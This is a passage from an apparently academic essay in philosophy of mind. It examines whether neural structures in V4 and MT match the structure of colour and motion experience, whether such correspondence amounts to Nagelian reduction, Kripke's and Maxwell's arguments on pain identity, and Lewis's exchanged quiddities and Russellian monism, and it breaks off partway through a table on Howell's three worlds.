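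Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is currently the best candidate for the neural basis of colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage. The difference between the two areas is good evidence that some neural structures fit colour space better than others, but weaker evidence that V4 has the structure of colour experience. Eight equally spaced points on a circle have 16 symmetries, so without labels the ring in V4 would fit the ring of colours in 16 ways. The eight colours also had the same lightness, and variation in lightness breaks many of the symmetries in the full colour space. Finally, the comparison used a standard colour space rather than the participants' own judgements.

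The mapping Brouwer and Heeger found is approximate and, at the level of voxels, many-to-one. Repeated presentations of the same colour produced slightly different patterns that clustered together, so several patterns corresponded to each colour. The ring in V4 also did not perfectly reproduce the spacing of the colours. We can't infer from this whether there is an exact isomorphism at a finer scale, because each voxel contains many thousands of neurons, and quite different patterns of firing could produce the same reading.

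Similar comparisons have succeeded beyond colour. Fink and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues asked people to rate how similar objects were in colour, shape, function and other respects, and found corresponding similarities in the activity of the visual cortex. But Fink and colleagues warn that a match means very little if researchers describe an experience too simply. For example, almost any part of the brain has two states that could correspond to hunger and fullness.

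These studies don't establish whether the match is with experience or with the stimulus, since changing the colour on a screen changes both. Krauskopf's fading disc suggests a better test. If activity for the centre of the disc came to resemble the normal response to red just as people began to see red there, it would match their experience rather than the light. Afterimages could also provide a test, because people see a colour with no corresponding light.

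### Motion

The directions in which something can move across a screen also form a circle. Upward motion looks more like motion up and to the right than like downward motion. Many neurons in the motion area MT respond most strongly to one direction, and more weakly the further the motion is from that direction. Similar directions therefore produce overlapping patterns of activity, and the population preserves the order of directions around the circle.

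In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of flickering dots was drifting. When they electrically stimulated a small cluster of MT neurons that preferred one direction, the monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction. The display was the same, so this result, unlike those from the scanner, does not depend on differences in the light. It also meets Paßler and Doerig's demand that a neural structure should influence what an observer reports. It does not show what the monkeys experienced, since stimulation could have changed their choices without changing how the dots looked.

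Experiences of motion are harder to identify by structure alone than experiences of colour. If we rotate every direction by the same angle, all the similarities between directions stay the same. It would then be impossible to align two people's judgements without labels, even if their experiences were identical. People do judge directions close to the horizontal and vertical more finely than oblique ones, which rules out most rotations but not a quarter turn. To distinguish up from left, we have to include relations to other experiences, such as the sense of balance or the feeling of moving one's eyes. For colour, Kawakita and colleagues also recommend collecting similarity judgements across the senses, reasoning that an experience with more relations is easier to identify uniquely.

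### Looking beyond isomorphism

Palmer considers whether biology could reveal differences in experience that behaviour cannot. He suggests studying changes within one person, because finding neural differences between two people would not tell us whether their experiences differed, and their reports can show only how each person's experiences relate to one another. He imagines a drug, invertacillin, that exchanges the pigments in two types of cone without affecting memory or language. Someone who took it would presumably report that blood now looked green and grass looked red. If we knew exactly what the drug had done, we could look for people whose visual systems were naturally in that condition, and infer that their colour experiences were reversed relative to other people's.

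The inference depends on the assumption that people with the same relevant biology have the same experiences. Palmer thinks this is very plausible for clones with identical nervous systems, but admits that nobody could confirm it directly, not even the clones. Puiu (2025), in *Does My Red Look Like Your Red?*, reports that the neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels found that different people's brains process colours in surprisingly similar ways. If similar brains give rise to similar experiences, this makes it more likely that most people see red alike, but the finding is not evidence for that assumption.

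The results so far therefore give no reason to choose between structuralism about consciousness and the view that experiences have intrinsic qualities. Structuralists need every colour to have its own place in the structure, and the 93 colours were distinct enough for a computer to match them fairly well by distance. This removes one obstacle to structuralism, but Russellian monists and dual-aspect monists can expect the same result. If similarities between colours depend on what each colour is like in itself, people with the same colour experiences will also agree about the similarities.

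Invertacillin would challenge structuralism more directly if colour space were symmetrical between red and green. The pattern of similarities among colours would then be the same before and after someone took the drug, yet that person would notice that blood looked different. A structuralist could answer that the change consists in a new relation between how blood looks now and how the person remembers it looking. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities would say that this relation is only a consequence of how blood looks now and how it looked before.

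## Does a one-to-one correspondence amount to a reduction?

Suppose neuroscientists found a brain state for every experience, with all the relations among experiences preserved among the brain states. Dual-aspect monists would welcome this result, though the evidence so far falls well short of it. On one influential account of reduction, however, the result would show that experience reduces to the brain, which they deny.

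### Bridge laws and what they leave unexplained

The account is Ernest Nagel's, which relies on bridge laws. In the textbook version, as *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* presents it, we need to find for each concept F in the theory we want to reduce a concept P in the other theory that applies to exactly the same things:

∀x (Fx ⇔ Px).

These links must hold by natural necessity and not by luck. A simple case shows how the reduction would work.

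1. Anyone whose brain is in state N soon enters state A.
2. People are in pain if and only if their brains are in state N.
3. People are anxious if and only if their brains are in state A.
4. So anyone in pain soon becomes anxious.

The first line is a law of neuroscience, the next two are bridge laws, and the last is a law of psychology. A complete correspondence between experience and the brain would provide every bridge law we need. If it also preserved the order of causes, the laws of psychology would follow from those of neuroscience.

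Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, replies that the bridge laws are what we wanted to explain. A derivation that starts from them cannot explain why state N comes with pain rather than an itch, or why it comes with any experience at all. Kim adds that several theories opposed to physicalism are compatible with the same laws, and some of them imply the laws. The table compares how these theories and the identity theory, on which pain is a brain state, explain the second line.

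| Theory | Why pain accompanies state N |
|---|---|
| Identity theory | Pain is state N |
| Double-aspect theory | Pain and N are two aspects of one event |
| Pre-established harmony | God set mind and body running in step |
| Occasionalism | God produces pain whenever N occurs |
| Epiphenomenalism | N causes pain, which has no effects of its own |

In 1950, Russell illustrated parallelism with an Englishman and a Frenchman who recite the Apostles' Creed at the same speed, each in his own language. We can infer what one is saying from what the other is saying, although neither causes the other to speak. We could translate every sentence without learning why they stay in time with each other.

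Kim prefers a different model of reduction. We first define a property by its causes and effects, then find what has those causes and effects, and finally explain how it does so. Biologists reduced the gene this way. They defined a gene as whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring, found that DNA does this, and used molecular biology to explain how. No bridge law remains unexplained, because being a gene consists in passing on those characteristics.

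But as Kim points out, defining a property by its causes and effects makes it relational. Anyone who thinks pain has a character beyond its relations will therefore reject the first step. Kim suspects that phenomenal properties can't be defined this way. He observes that engineers can design machines that perceive and draw inferences, but we have no idea how to begin designing one that feels, except by copying a creature that already does.

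Kim's criticism of Nagel is convincing, but it does not make correspondence irrelevant. Kim (1992) had argued earlier, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, that a reduction worth having must identify the properties of one theory with those of the other. Two properties can be identical only if they always occur together. A perfect correspondence would therefore meet one condition for this kind of reduction, but it would not establish that the properties are identical.

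### The direction of reduction

Reduction is supposed to run only one way. But if f is an isomorphism from experiences to brain states, then its inverse, f⁻¹, is an isomorphism from brain states to experiences, so the correspondence alone does not show that experiences reduce to brain states.

Nagel's derivation does not provide the missing direction. If we start with the law that anyone in pain soon becomes anxious and keep the same two bridge laws, we can derive the law that state A follows state N. Psychology would then have reduced this piece of neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that derivability does not guarantee asymmetry, and that on Nagel's formal conditions every theory reduces to itself. The philosopher George Berkeley, who held that tables and chairs are collections of ideas, would have accepted a reduction of the physical to the mental.

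Neuroscience covers much that psychology does not, such as the control of breathing during sleep. This wider scope does not show that the states both sciences describe are more fundamentally neural than mental. A physicalist has to argue for that separately, for example by pointing out that physical processes existed long before brains did. Russellian monists would reply that those processes had intrinsic natures too.

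Some philosophers of science have nevertheless come close to treating a structural match as a reduction. John Bickle describes the smoothest reductions as those in which the new theory yields an exact "isomorphic image" of the old one, and he takes the matching terms to refer to the same things. C. Ulises Moulines objected to an earlier approach of this general kind, writing that unless we also relate the things the two theories are about, we have only "an ad hoc mathematical relationship between two sets of structures". Newman's theorem supports his objection. Bickle's inference is reasonable if the old theory captures everything that matters about its subject, because the image then leaves nothing out. Structuralists and their opponents disagree about whether a theory of colour similarities does this for colour experience.

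### Breaking the correspondence or keeping it

Most philosophers who deny that the mind reduces to the brain have attacked the bridge laws. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that an identity theorist must find one physical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. He thought such a state very unlikely to exist. In 1974 Jerry Fodor developed this argument, known as the argument from multiple realisation, into a general defence of sciences such as psychology and economics.

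An obvious response is to combine the different states. If pain corresponds to one state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, then in all of them it corresponds to the property of being in one of those three states. Fodor replied that bridge laws have to connect scientific kinds, and that this combined property is not a kind.

Kim turns this reply against Fodor with the example of jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we had examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but then discovered that every piece was jadeite. We would have no evidence about nephrite, so "jade is green" would not be the kind of law that observed cases support. Kim argues that if the physical basis of pain is as mixed as Fodor believes, pain is no more a scientific kind than jade is. Psychology would then divide into separate theories of human pain, reptile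 pain and so on, each of which could have its own bridge laws.

Donald Davidson's 1970 argument has a different basis. Davidson believed that each mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. When we attribute beliefs to people, we have to treat them as broadly rational, and physics has no such requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kim's reconstruction of this argument. Suppose that rationality requires one belief to lead to another, and that strict laws tie each belief to a brain state. Rationality would then also require the first brain state to lead to the second, although physical states ought to follow one another for physical reasons. Steven Yalowitz objects that if the connection between the beliefs allows exceptions, so does the connection between the brain states, and rationality no longer constrains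 the physical in a troubling way.

Even if Davidson is right about beliefs, his argument does not extend easily to sensations. We can find out that orange looks more like red than like blue to someone without considering whether they are rational.

Dual-aspect monists can accept all the bridge laws. Spinoza's parallelism requires a complete correspondence, although Atmanspacher expects a looser one. Discovering more correlations would therefore not refute their claim of irreducibility. If scientists found the same physical basis for pain in octopuses and humans, Putnam's argument would fail, but Spinoza's would be unaffected. In Kim's view, it is at least coherent to hold that mental properties have their own intrinsic natures and are also linked by law to neural counterparts. But dual-aspect monists cannot use a failed correspondence as evidence of irreducibility. They have to show that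 two things can match perfectly without being related as water is to H₂O.

### One property under two concepts

In *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, Soames (2015) names U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart, David Lewis and David Armstrong as the leading early identity theorists. They wanted to secure the reality of pains, not deny it, by identifying pains with something in the brain.

Smart relied on Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. In 1959 he argued that science was increasingly able to explain organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms. If sensations were something extra, they would be the one exception, and science would need special laws to connect them to the brain. If sensations are brain processes, no such laws are needed, just as no law is needed to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens.

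This is a good argument against mind-body parallelism. It has less force against dual-aspect monism, which also holds that there is only one event and so needs no law to correlate two events. The remaining disagreement is whether that event has an aspect that physical descriptions leave out. By Ockham's razor, we should not add such an aspect without a reason, but dual-aspect monists can say that Mary's case provides one.

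Brian Loar and David Papineau answer that Mary lacks a concept rather than a fact. A scientist thinks of a brain property through a theory, while someone who has seen red can think of the same property by having or recalling the experience. When Mary leaves her room, she acquires this second way of thinking about a property she already knew. Pereira (2023), in *Bealer to Kripke, On Mental Properties*, suggests that mind-brain identities may seem contingent because people mistake a difference between concepts for a difference between properties.

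Chalmers and Jackson would contrast this with the case of water, where reasoning from the physical facts is enough. Loar could reply that we should expect this difference, because the concept of water includes a rough description of water's behaviour, which chemistry can explain, whereas a concept based on recalling an experience contains no description for neuroscience to match.

The reply shows how an identity could hold even if nobody can derive it, but it gives no reason to believe that one does. Papineau and other physicalists argue for the identity on grounds of causation and simplicity. The reply also brings physicalism close to dual-aspect monism, since both views now hold that people conceive of one reality in two ways and that no reasoning leads from one conception to the other.

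### Kripke and Maxwell on pain

The early identity theorists thought that pain was a brain state but might not have been. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1980) argued that these claims cannot both be true. He called a term a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else could have invented them. Franklin therefore might not have been the inventor of bifocals. If both terms in a true identity are rigid, however, the identity is necessary. Kripke derived this from two principles of logic.

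1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself.
2. If a and b are the same thing, whatever is true of a is true of b.
3. It is true of a that it is necessarily identical with a.
4. So if a and b are the same thing, b is necessarily identical with a.

Kripke took "pain" and "the stimulation of C-fibres" to be rigid designators. If pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, neither could exist without the other. Yet it certainly seems that C-fibres could fire in a creature that felt nothing.

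Heat seems to raise the same problem. Heat is necessarily the motion of molecules, but we seem able to imagine heat without such motion. Kripke explained this as a mistake. We are really imagining something else causing the feeling that heat gives us, and that feeling is not heat. An identity theorist cannot explain the case of pain in the same way, because a state that feels exactly like pain is pain, so we cannot separate pain from how it feels.

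Kripke also put the point in terms of God creating the world. To create heat, God only had to make the molecules move. Making them feel hot to someone was a further task. God could apparently create creatures with active C-fibres and still have to decide whether they felt pain, a tickle or nothing. If that decision really was open, pain is not the stimulation of C-fibres.

Kripke admitted that he had not ruled out every reply open to the identity theorist. His argument excludes one explanation of why the connection seems contingent, and *The Psychophysical Nexus* (Thomas Nagel, 2002) offers another. When Nagel imagines a zombie, he first pictures a body from outside and then imagines that it has no point of view. These acts of imagination are so different that the first could never interfere with the second. A zombie would therefore seem possible even if the physical state and the experience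 were inseparable. Nagel's argument greatly weakens the evidence that they are separable, though it does not show that they are inseparable.

In 1978 Grover Maxwell drew on Russellian monism to answer Kripke, who had assumed that we know what the stimulation of C-fibres is and can therefore imagine it without pain. Strawson (2022) quotes Russell's remark that "we know nothing about the intrinsic quality of physical events" except when those events are our own experiences. If so, a term from neuroscience may refer to a brain event only as whatever occupies a certain place in a network of causes. Nagel summarises Maxwell's position as the view that physical concepts can refer non-rigidly to the same things that mental concepts refer to rigidly.

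In that case, the phrase "the stimulation of C-fibres" would work like "the inventor of bifocals". Pain occupies the relevant place in the actual world, but something painless could have occupied it instead. When we seem to imagine the stimulation of C-fibres without pain, we imagine this other thing with the same causes and effects. This explains the apparent contingency in the same way as in the case of heat, except that here the physical term picks out its object by a contingent feature.

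Kripke partly answered this in advance by saying that if "C-fibres" was not rigid, we should substitute a term that was. Maxwell can accept the substitution. A rigid term would refer to the event itself, and we would no longer have a clear idea of that event occurring without pain, since pain is all we know of its intrinsic nature.

Maxwell's answer succeeds if Russell was right about physics, but it defends the identity of pain with a brain event by making the event's intrinsic nature mental. Smart would not have thought this vindicated physicalism. Nagel objects that Maxwell's answer comes too close to reducing the physical to the mental, and he thinks physical properties are also intrinsic.

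### Two formulations of mechanics

Physicists often describe one system in two ways without asking which description is correct. Williams compares his model of equivalent structural and qualitative descriptions with the different formulations of classical mechanics. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k is a simple example. Let x be its distance from its resting position. In Newton's formulation, the spring exerts a force −kx, so

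m · d²x/dt² = −kx.

In William Rowan Hamilton's formulation, we begin with the energy, written in terms of position and momentum p:

H = p²/2m + kx²/2.

Hamilton's rules then give two equations:

dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx.

The first of these equations implies that p is mass times velocity, and substituting this into the second gives Newton's equation again. The two formulations predict the same motion, and most physicists take them to state the same facts about the weight. Some philosophers of physics, including Jill North, disagree because the mathematical spaces used in different formulations have different amounts of structure.

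Matching equations are not enough for two descriptions to state the same facts. In a circuit made from a coil and a capacitor, the charge q obeys

L · d²q/dt² = −q/C,

where L and C describe the coil and the capacitor. This has the same form as Newton's equation for the spring, and with suitable values the charge and the weight will oscillate in perfect step. But nobody thinks that charge is a distance. Newton's and Hamilton's equations describe the same facts because they are both about this weight, and because we can define the quantities in one by means of those in the other. A weight of 2 kilograms moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second, and no experiment is needed to discover this.

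The comparison with mind and brain fails at this point. Researchers have to discover which brain state goes with orange, and knowing that state would not let Mary work out what orange looks like. Williams says he knows of no way to derive qualities from structure and does not believe there is one. In his model, the colours and the active cells are interchangeable only because he supplied the code that connects them.

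If mind and brain were related like the two formulations of mechanics, neither would be more basic, as dual-aspect monists believe, but someone could calculate each from the other, which they deny. The descriptions of the spring and the circuit match without either being derivable from the other, but they describe two different things. Dual-aspect monists need two matching descriptions of one thing, neither derivable from the other, and mechanics does not provide an example of this.

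### Whether aspects are descriptions or properties

Dual-aspect monists therefore face a dilemma about what an aspect is. Suppose first that aspects are only ways of describing or knowing one reality. If that reality is physical, the view is hard to distinguish from Papineau's physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicalists of this kind also deny that we can derive all truths about experience from structural truths by reasoning alone. If the reality is neither mental nor physical, the view becomes a neutral identity theory, on which "pain" and "state N" are two names for something neutral.

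If the aspects are instead real properties, then one event has both a physical and a mental property, and neither reduces to the other. This is property dualism, and it again raises the question of why the two properties go together. Kim makes a similar criticism of non-reductive materialism, which he calls "an inherently unstable position" that threatens to collapse into reductionism or a more serious dualism.

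Atmanspacher accepts that aspects are ways of knowing. He combines a dualism about knowledge with a monism about what exists, and denies that this makes him a physicalist, because on his view the physical, like the mental, is only an aspect. This is a fair answer to the charge of physicalism, and it amounts to accepting the neutral identity theory, which is a consistent position.

Kripke's point about pain causes more trouble for the view that the mental aspect is only a way in which a neutral reality appears. The appearance itself still has to exist, and in the case of pain the appearance is the pain. We can call the morning star only an appearance of Venus because Venus is there whether or not anyone looks at it, but we can't dismiss a pain this way, since how it appears is what we were trying to explain. So at least the mental aspect seems to be a real feature of the world and not merely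 a description of it.

Nagel accepts that both aspects are real. He proposes that a mental state has a dual essence, so the feeling and the physiology both belong to it necessarily. On this view zombies are impossible, whereas most property dualists think only the laws of nature prevent them. Nagel rejects property dualism because it adds mental properties to physical events without making the link between them intelligible.

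Nagel recognizes that necessity alone does not make the link intelligible either. He expects that people will need new concepts, and he uses fire to illustrate how concepts can change what seems possible. Before modern chemistry, people could imagine a fire that went on burning in a small airtight box. Once they understood that fire is rapid oxidation, they could see that it must use up the oxygen and go out. A future concept might similarly let people see why a certain brain state has to be painful.

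If someone found such a concept, we could derive both the feeling and the physiology from whatever it described. Neither would reduce to the other, so the central claim of dual-aspect monism would still hold. But both would reduce to a third thing, and Atmanspacher denies that mind and matter reduce even to the neutral reality. Nagel, by contrast, is sympathetic to reducing the mental and the physical to a common element, though he does not claim to know what that element is.

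## Could intrinsic natures be exchanged while the structure stays the same?

Nagel hopes for a common element beneath the mental and the physical, and Russellian monists think that quiddities are that element. If they are right, it matters whether a quiddity could have had a different place in the structure that physicists describe. Suppose the quiddities that underlie mass and charge had traded places, so that each did what the other actually does. David Lewis argued in *Ramseyan Humility* (2009) that every structural truth would still hold. He was comparing two ways the world could have been all along, not describing a change that someone might witness.

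### Lewis's exchange

Lewis starts from a true and complete theory of physics, in which each fundamental property has its own role. A property's role is what things with that property do, according to the laws of nature. A miniature world illustrates the argument. It has four particles (a, b, c and d), one kind of charge, and two laws: things with mass attract one another, and things with charge repel one another. In case 1, the quiddity Q₁ fills the mass role and Q₂ fills the charge role. In case 2, Q₁ and Q₂ have changed places everywhere.

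| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiddity of a and b | Q₁ | Q₂ |
| Quiddity of c and d | Q₂ | Q₁ |
| What a and b do | attract each other | attract each other |
| What c and d do | repel each other | repel each other |
| "Things with Q₁ attract one another, and things with Q₂ repel one another" | true | false |
| "There are properties X and Y such that things with X attract one another and things with Y repel one another" | true (X is Q₁, Y is Q₂) | true (X is Q₂, Y is Q₁) |

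The last row gives the theory's Ramsey sentence, which is true in both cases because it requires only that some property fill each role. The particles also move the same way in both cases, so an observer would see no difference.

Newman's theorem is a problem only if the relations are left unspecified. Here the Ramsey sentence specifies attraction and repulsion and could easily have been false, yet it still does not distinguish the original case from the exchanged one. The exchange also differs from an inverted spectrum, which goes unnoticed only if colour space is symmetrical. Attraction and repulsion are not at all alike, but the exchange needs no symmetry between them because each quiddity takes over the other's role and the roles themselves stay the same.

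Lewis needs two assumptions to show that case 2 is possible and distinct from case 1. One is that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, so we can recombine them freely. For example, if Melbourne could be flat while Sydney is hilly, then Melbourne could also be hilly while Sydney is flat. Lewis applies this principle to properties of the same category. The other, known as quidditism, is that two possible worlds can differ only in which property fills which role. Lewis also gives a version of the argument in which a property that does nothing in our world, or does not occur in it, replaces one that is active here.

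Curtis (2016), in *Lewisian quidditism, humility, and diffidence*, finds a puzzle in how Lewis gets to case 2. Lewis wrote as if we could take properties out of some things and put them in others. But he also believed that a property is the set of everything that has it in any possible world, and we cannot move a set within a world. Curtis's solution is to rearrange duplicates of the particles instead. By Lewis's own principle, there is a possible world in which duplicates of c and d are where a and b are in case 1, and vice versa. Duplicates share their fundamental properties, so the duplicates of c and d have Q₂. Lewis thought that the roles in a world depend only on how things are arranged in space and time. The duplicates of c and d are now in the places where attraction occurs, so Q₂ has the mass role.

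This repair works for Lewis, but it depends on his view of laws. Someone who thinks that c and d repel each other because of their intrinsic natures will expect their duplicates to repel each other wherever we put them.

### Not knowing and not determining

Lewis concluded that we can know that exactly one property fills the mass role, but can never know which property it is. He called this conclusion Humility. It did not trouble him, and he asked, "Who ever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?"

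Humility is about what we can know, so it differs from the claim that structure does not determine which quiddity fills which role. The rules of chess do not determine whether the pieces are wood or plastic, but anyone at the board can see which they are. The digits of a very long number do determine whether it is prime, even if nobody ever works it out. So Lewis needs a further argument to get from the two cases to our ignorance.

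Lewis assumed that the evidence for a theory consists of its successful predictions, and he proved that the theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same logical consequences about what we observe. Any evidence for the theory would therefore support the Ramsey sentence equally. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, doubts every step of this argument. An observation can support a theory that only makes the observation more probable. Predictions also include more than logical consequences. "I have a hand" and "I have something" have the same logical consequences in a language without the word "hand", but only someone who accepts the first should expect to have a limb.

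Schwarz describes a more natural argument. We know mass only as whatever fills a certain role, so an experiment that shows that electrons have mass shows only that they have whatever fills that role. The result would be the same if something else filled it. We probably know water, too, only as whatever fills a certain role. If so, seeing water doesn't rule out a substitute for mass, even if water must contain hydrogen, hydrogen must contain protons and protons must have mass.

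Other critics think Lewis's standard for knowledge was too strict. Ann Whittle appeals to a more lenient account of what it takes to identify a property. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that Lewis's strict account captures at least one legitimate sense of identifying something. If both are right, we can identify mass in one sense but not in another.

Lewis also noticed a possible exception to Humility, which Majeed (2016) examines. If all fundamental properties are qualities of experience, and having an experience is enough to know its quality, then we could identify some of the fillers. A panpsychist could therefore accept that structure leaves the fillers open and still reject Humility. But this requires that someone with a headache be acquainted with the fundamental properties that make it up, and we do not seem to learn anything about electrons by having a headache.

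### Structure or dispositions all the way down

If nothing fills the roles in a structure, there are no intrinsic natures to exchange. Ladyman and Ross hold that there is only structure, a view they call ontic structural realism. In *Particles, causation, and the metaphysics of structure*, Chakravartty (2015) distinguishes two forms of structuralism about particles. Eliminative structuralists deny that particles exist as things and treat "electron" as a convenient way of talking about a structure. Non-eliminative structuralists accept that particles exist but hold that a particle's relations make it the kind of particle it is.

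Part of the motivation for eliminating particles comes from how physicists count arrangements. Two coins can be placed in two boxes in four ways: both on the left, both on the right, and two ways with one in each box. In quantum theory, two photons in the same state apart from their positions have only three arrangements, because exchanging the photons does not produce a new one. Eliminative structuralists conclude that there were no individual things to exchange.

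Lewis could have accepted this, since he believed that merely exchanging two individuals gives us the same possibility. But his argument exchanges properties, and the way physicists count photons has no bearing on exchanging the fillers of mass and charge. Still, a structuralist can reasonably ask why properties should be different. If exchanging particles makes no difference because everything else stays the same, perhaps exchanging quiddities makes no difference either, and the two columns of the table describe the same possibility.

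The usual objection to ontic structural realism is that relations need something to relate. Chairs can stand around a table only if there are chairs. On its own, a relation such as being next to something is abstract, and abstract things cannot cause anything. Steven French answers that the structure described by quantum theory is itself the concrete system, not a pattern the system has, and so can have causal powers of its own. Chakravartty objects that this answer relies on a new kind of thing, a relation that exists in space and time without relating anything, and that its defenders can say nothing further about it.

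Non-eliminative structuralists such as Michael Esfeld seem better off, because they accept that there are particles to stand in the relations. But they struggle to say what a particle is. If we describe each particle only by its relations to the others, our descriptions are circular. These structuralists too have to take something as basic, namely things whose nature consists entirely in how they relate to other things. Chakravartty thinks reasonable people can accept or reject these posits, and that neither physics nor philosophy forces the choice. He recommends believing in particles while suspending judgement about their ultimate nature.

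Quiddities are also basic, and nobody can explain them further. Even if relations need something to relate, the particles themselves might be enough. It takes another argument to show that the particles must have hidden qualities.

Alexander Bird holds a similar view about properties. He thinks that fundamental properties are powers and that a power's role makes it the property it is, so anything that took over charge's role would be charge. Critics object that if each power is only a tendency to bring about other powers, none has a definite identity. Bird replies that the network of powers can give each one a unique position if the network has no symmetry. This is Kleiner's automorphism test applied to physics.

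John Hawthorne objects, in effect, that a symmetrical network is just as possible. Hiddleston (2017), in *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, gives a simplified example with matter and antimatter. Protons bond with protons and antiprotons with antiprotons, but a proton and an antiproton destroy each other. Suppose the laws are exactly the same for both kinds. Any description of one kind that does not name a particular kind is then also true of the other, yet they are two kinds. If such a world is possible, roles do not always fully identify powers. Bird could still be right about our world if its laws are asymmetrical enough.

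### Doubts about the distinction itself

Such an exchange seems to presuppose a clear line between structure and the intrinsic natures that underlie it. Alyssa Ney has objected that physicists describe intrinsic properties such as shape, though on Pereboom's definition shape is only relatively intrinsic. In a 2015 paper, Ney also examines and rejects the reasons for thinking that physics leaves something hidden.

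In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, Stoljar objects more systematically to Chalmers's argument that we can derive only more structure and dynamics from structure and dynamics, and never consciousness. He considers three meanings of "structural" and concludes that the argument fails on each.

If a structural truth is one about relations, then non-structural truths can follow from structural ones. We can work out the shape of a region of space from truths about the relations between its points, and having a shape is not a relation. Some truths about consciousness would also be structural, such as that one pain is more intense than another. Alter replies that such a truth is not solely about a relation, since it is also about pain. Stoljar points out that, by the same reasoning, the truth that the earth is heavier than the moon is not solely about a relation either.

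Pereboom's distinction gives a better definition, on which structural truths concern only extrinsic or relatively intrinsic properties. The argument then requires that some experiences involve absolutely intrinsic properties. Stoljar thinks this is an open question. When someone feels as if they are touching velvet, the feeling doesn't show whether it depends on relations among parts. Pereboom once argued that introspection presents experiences as simple. He no longer relies on this argument, which would not have suited most Russellian monists anyway, since they think quiddities make up experiences.

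Pereboom also has an argument modelled on the zombie argument. He argues that, for any set of truths about relational properties, we can conceive of them all holding while nobody feels velvet, so the feeling must involve more than relational properties. Stoljar replies that these truths include ones nobody has discovered, and we can't tell whether those would leave the feeling out. Russellian monists can't easily object, because they make the same appeal to ignorance when they deny that a full zombie world is conceivable.

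Chalmers has since defined a structural truth as one that we can express in a Ramsey sentence using only words for space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. Stoljar asks what the words for space mean. On one account that Chalmers has discussed, they refer to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences, but then structural truths already imply truths about experience. If we define the words by laws and logic alone, the structural truths leave out too much. Someone who knew every structural truth about the time before life began would know that certain things had certain properties connected by laws, but not that a volcano had erupted. Chalmers could treat the words as basic, but Stoljar replies that we would still need to know which words count as spatial, and that the list may have no definite end.

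Stoljar proposes instead that the properties we are missing are those a completed physics would describe, whether or not they are structural. He calls this Nagelian monism, after Thomas Nagel. His criticism is less of a problem for Lewis, who does not need a general definition of structure, only a theory, a choice of terms to replace with variables, and more than one possible way of filling the roles.

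Hiddleston himself criticizes the idea that something other than mass must fill the mass role. Having a mass of 1 gram is a property of objects. That property has its own properties, such as being less than 2 grams and making things accelerate at a certain rate under a certain force. The role consists of these properties, so the mass of 1 gram itself has the role.

Hiddleston also thinks that Lewis allows far too much exchange. If properties have no necessary connection with their roles, a mass of 1 gram could have had the role of being a fried egg. Hiddleston finds this absurd. He defends a middle position on which a property has parts of its role necessarily, but its role does not fully identify it. Mass could not trade places with being a fried egg, but matter and antimatter could be exchanged in the symmetrical world. In one example, Abbie is a physicist in a world with more matter than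 antimatter, and her counterpart lives in a world where the two are exchanged. Each uses "electron" for the particles that hold up her desk, and each knows which particles she means. Hiddleston concludes that nothing is hidden from either of them, and that the two kinds of particle are different but not because of any inner quality.

Even if Lewis's argument succeeds, it does not give quiddities a character that could help make up an experience, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get from it to Russellian monism. Two perfectly similar iron spheres can be distinct without differing in any quality, and the same may be true of two properties. Lewis's quiddities are featureless in this way. Alter and Pereboom's point that Russellian monism does not depend on structuralism about physics helps somewhat. A Russellian monist can agree that mass itself fills the mass role and that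 physicists refer to it, and add that mass has a character they don't describe. But the reason for adding this has to come from consciousness, because the possibility of exchanging intrinsic natures does not supply it.

### Exchanged quiddities and physicalism

Suppose that quiddities have a character and make up experience. A world with different quiddities could then have the same brains and behaviour as ours but different experiences, or none. Barbara Montero argues that quiddities count as physical because they underlie the whole material world and do not exist just for the sake of minds. Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, replies that if other quiddities could have supported the same structure without any experience, the structure did not need the ones we have. Ours differ from those alternatives because they give rise to experience.

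Morris illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Howell. A schmair is exactly like a chair, except that a zombie who sits in one becomes conscious. Schmairs hold people up as well as chairs do, but most physicalists would not want to include them in their account of what exists. Morris thinks the actual quiddities would be like schmairs, and that a theory that includes them would be at best a borderline case of physicalism.

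The argument is conditional, since Morris does not claim that quiddities could be exchanged. But Russellian physicalists often rely on that possibility in their reply to the zombie argument. If they deny that a structural zombie world is possible, they have to explain why it seems conceivable. Morris suggests they could say that it seems conceivable because the language of physics does not describe the world completely. This explanation is coherent, though more traditional physicalists can offer a very similar one.

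A world with our structure but no quiddities would be even more awkward for Russellian monists. If structure can exist without a ground, they can no longer claim to solve two problems with one assumption, because structure would not need a ground.

### Howell's three worlds

Russellian monists claimed that their view allows a headache to help cause someone to reach for an aspirin. Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, uses exchanged quiddities, or intrinsic natures, to argue that it does not. Suppose that phenomenal redness (R) and phenomenal greenness (G) both occur as quiddities of particles.

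| World | What underlies negative charge | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | R | – |
| w₂ | G | R underlies a kind of spin instead |
| w₃ | R or G | The same laws govern both |

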